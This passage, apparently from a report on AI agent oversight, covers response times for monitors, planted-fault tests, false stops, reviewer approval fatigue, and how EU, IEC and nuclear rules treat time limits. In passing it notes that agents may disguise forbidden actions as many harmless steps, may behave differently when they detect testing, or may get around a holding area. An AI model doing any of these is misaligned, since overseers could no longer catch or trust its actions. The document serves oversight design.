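The kind of check also affected how often the plant stopped. In one set of tests, GPT-5 nano could intervene every 5 minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in 9 scenarios without a check, in 11 when a second call to the same model reviewed the proposals, and in 5 with fixed rules on evidence, permissions and procedures. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, followed the same pattern in the other set, with 13, 15 and 7 stops. Larger models gained less from the rules, and one did slightly worse with them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once,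 so small differences could be due to chance, but they point out that a model reviewing its own proposals may repeat its errors.

In the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions examined could keep the plant within its limits. The best available response was to hand the problem to a person or let the plant shut down. An oversight system needs a fallback like this for cases where no good action exists.

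In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) simulated a set of mixing tanks and a stirred reactor. Fixed rules and a simulation check each plan the language model proposes before any command reaches the equipment. If the model finds no acceptable plan within a time limit, a safety system takes over. Runs with GPT-4.1-mini took an average of 33 seconds for the tanks and 52 seconds for the reactor, and Vyas and colleagues rule out the method for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

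The reactor tests allowed five attempts. With the cooling valve stuck almost shut, GPT-4o-mini found an acceptable plan in only 4 of 10 runs, mostly because it used up its attempts on plans that the check rejected. Limiting the number of attempts limits the total time only if each attempt has a maximum duration. For example, five attempts of at most 20 seconds each take no more than 100 seconds, which a designer can compare with the time to the plant stop.

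### Planted faults, and a new test for each new model

The company can check whether the parts of the redesigned oversight work together by timing the whole chain, from a scripted forbidden command until the agent has lost its access and the holding area is frozen. Testing each part separately would not show this.

The tests should also disable parts of the oversight. The agent should pause a minute after the monitor is switched off, and a payment should fail if its check is blocked. Some tests should take place early on a Sunday morning, when OpenAI's alert of 19 July arrived, because oversight also depends on the employee who has to judge the alert.

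If 300 planted faults produce no late stops, the statistical rule used to set test lengths for vehicles supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one similar fault in 100 would be handled late. At 125 seconds each, the tests take about ten and a half hours on one copy of the system. They can reveal a limit that doesn't work, but the maximum time still comes from the design.

A script sends its forbidden command openly, whereas an agent might spread the same action over ten individually harmless steps. The test set therefore also needs disguised versions, which test what the monitor recognises as well as how fast it responds. Bengio and colleagues note that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may then behave differently. A script avoids this problem because the supervised agent does not have to take part in the timing test.

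A new model can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers can usually show that an update to conventional software leaves other functions unchanged. Adelard warns that changing an AI model, its data or its training alters behaviour in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, even in areas that seem unrelated, so a company has to repeat far more of the tests. The same applies if the monitor is a language model, since a new version could be slower or miss different faults.

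Cloud providers may also change a model without notice. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, recommend fixing the model version, recording it with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults at each update. They would accept the new version if its proposals pass the safety check, even if the wording differs.

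An estimate of the available time based on the agent's usual speed may be wrong for the next model, whereas the one-hour delay lasts an hour however fast the agent works. The delay still needs to be tested with each new model, because a more capable agent may find a way around the holding area.

### Slower work and false stops

In the redesigned example, suppose the agent takes ten irreversible actions during its two-hour session. Each waits up to a minute for an automatic check, and the check refers one to an employee, who takes 20 minutes to review it. The session then lasts up to 150 minutes instead of 120, and the last reversible change takes effect an hour after the session ends.

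The delays add up when each change has to take effect before the next can begin, so five such changes would add five hours. The company can avoid most of this delay by giving the agent a private copy of the system where its changes apply immediately. It also needs a way for a person to release a change early, since holding an urgent security fix for an hour may leave the system open to attack.

False stops come from the monitor's false alarms. If one verdict in 1,000 is a false alarm, a session with 120 verdicts has an 11% chance of at least one. A company that runs 50 sessions a day would have about six false stops daily. At 20 minutes each, they would take an employee two hours.

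The long delay makes it possible to reduce false stops. If the program acts only after two alarms in a row, the handling time rises from 125 to 185 seconds, still far below half an hour. False stops would fall to about one in 8,400 sessions if the errors were independent. Independence is more likely if a different monitor gives the second verdict.

Adelard advises against reading a monitor's reported confidence as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation, because the value usually comes from the same model whose judgement is in doubt. This weakens the case for stopping the agent only when the monitor reports high confidence.

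### Approval by habit

People cannot examine a large number of requests, so asking a person before every action may be less safe than it seems. If an employee receives 200 requests a day and needs 2 minutes to examine each, the work takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. At 5 seconds each, it takes about 17 minutes. An employee with other duties will probably spend closer to 5 seconds on each, especially if almost every request turns out to be harmless.

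Companies that build agents report this drift. According to Bengio and colleagues, Perplexity and Anthropic both told the US standards agency NIST that users who see many confirmation requests start approving them without scrutiny. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview adds that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to provide less of it. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit the habit by wearing reviewers down with requests or by showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

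The evidence is mostly descriptive, and companies that sell agents have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic has measured how people use its agents, and Bengio and colleagues summarise the result without giving figures. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

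That change of form introduces a deadline that approving each action doesn't have, because a user who watches and interrupts has to notice the fault and react within the available time. This can work for changes that sit in a holding area for an hour, but the interruption comes too late for an email or an instant payment. A company could therefore let experienced users switch off approval for reversible actions and keep it for the others. In the redesigned session, the employee then has one request to judge in two and a half hours.

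Bengio and colleagues also describe graduated autonomy, in which a company relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. If a reviewer has approved 30,000 requests out of habit, without reading most of them, those approvals are weaker evidence of reliability than 30,000 actions known to be harmless. The company would have to examine a sample of the approved actions afterwards, or plant some harmful requests and count how many the reviewer refuses. The planted requests would also give the reviewer occasional practice in refusing requests.

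### Whether current rules set a time limit

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. They must be able to intervene, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit. A stop button that works within a second would satisfy the requirement for a way to interrupt the system, even if the first warning reached a person hours after the fault.

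More detailed requirements may come from European standards, but Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the standard on human oversight was still a working draft. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026. The duties for high-risk systems have moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

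A single time limit for all AI systems would make little sense, because the available time can range from seconds to weeks even for one agent. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping can specify 4 seconds and 10 seconds because it covers one function of one kind of machine. A general law could instead follow IEC 61511, which requires engineers to specify, for each safety function, a response time that fits within the process safety time. The AI company would then have to state the available time for each type of action and show that its oversight is faster.

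The Singapore Consensus comes closest to meeting the eight requirements. Its companion report calls for a stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with, monitoring that runs independently of the agent, and human approval that depends on how reversible an action is. Its principles on interrupting and overseeing agents set no time limit. They ask companies that use agents to choose intervention thresholds in proportion to an anomaly's severity. Severity alone is not enough to set priorities, since deleting a database may look equally severe in a log whether or not it has a 30-day backup, but only the backup leaves time to respond.

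The companion report also excludes agents that work as their developers built them but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Its controls are meant for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused, so it largely leaves out agents that conceal their actions.

ONR commissioned Adelard's study to help decide how to regulate AI in nuclear plants, but the study is not itself a regulation. Adelard says that any monitor needs a recovery strategy, which usually means reaching a safe state or handing over to another system. A conventional system can rarely do the AI's job, so Adelard expects the handover to go to a person. Adelard also says that human oversight should prevent or control failures "in a timely manner", but gives no figure, and lists the requirements for monitoring autonomous AI among the subjects that need more research.

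If ONR applied its 30-minute rule for operators to an AI system that hands over control, the plant would have to stay safe for half an hour without action from either the AI or the operator, so the designers would need an automatic safe state that lasts that long.
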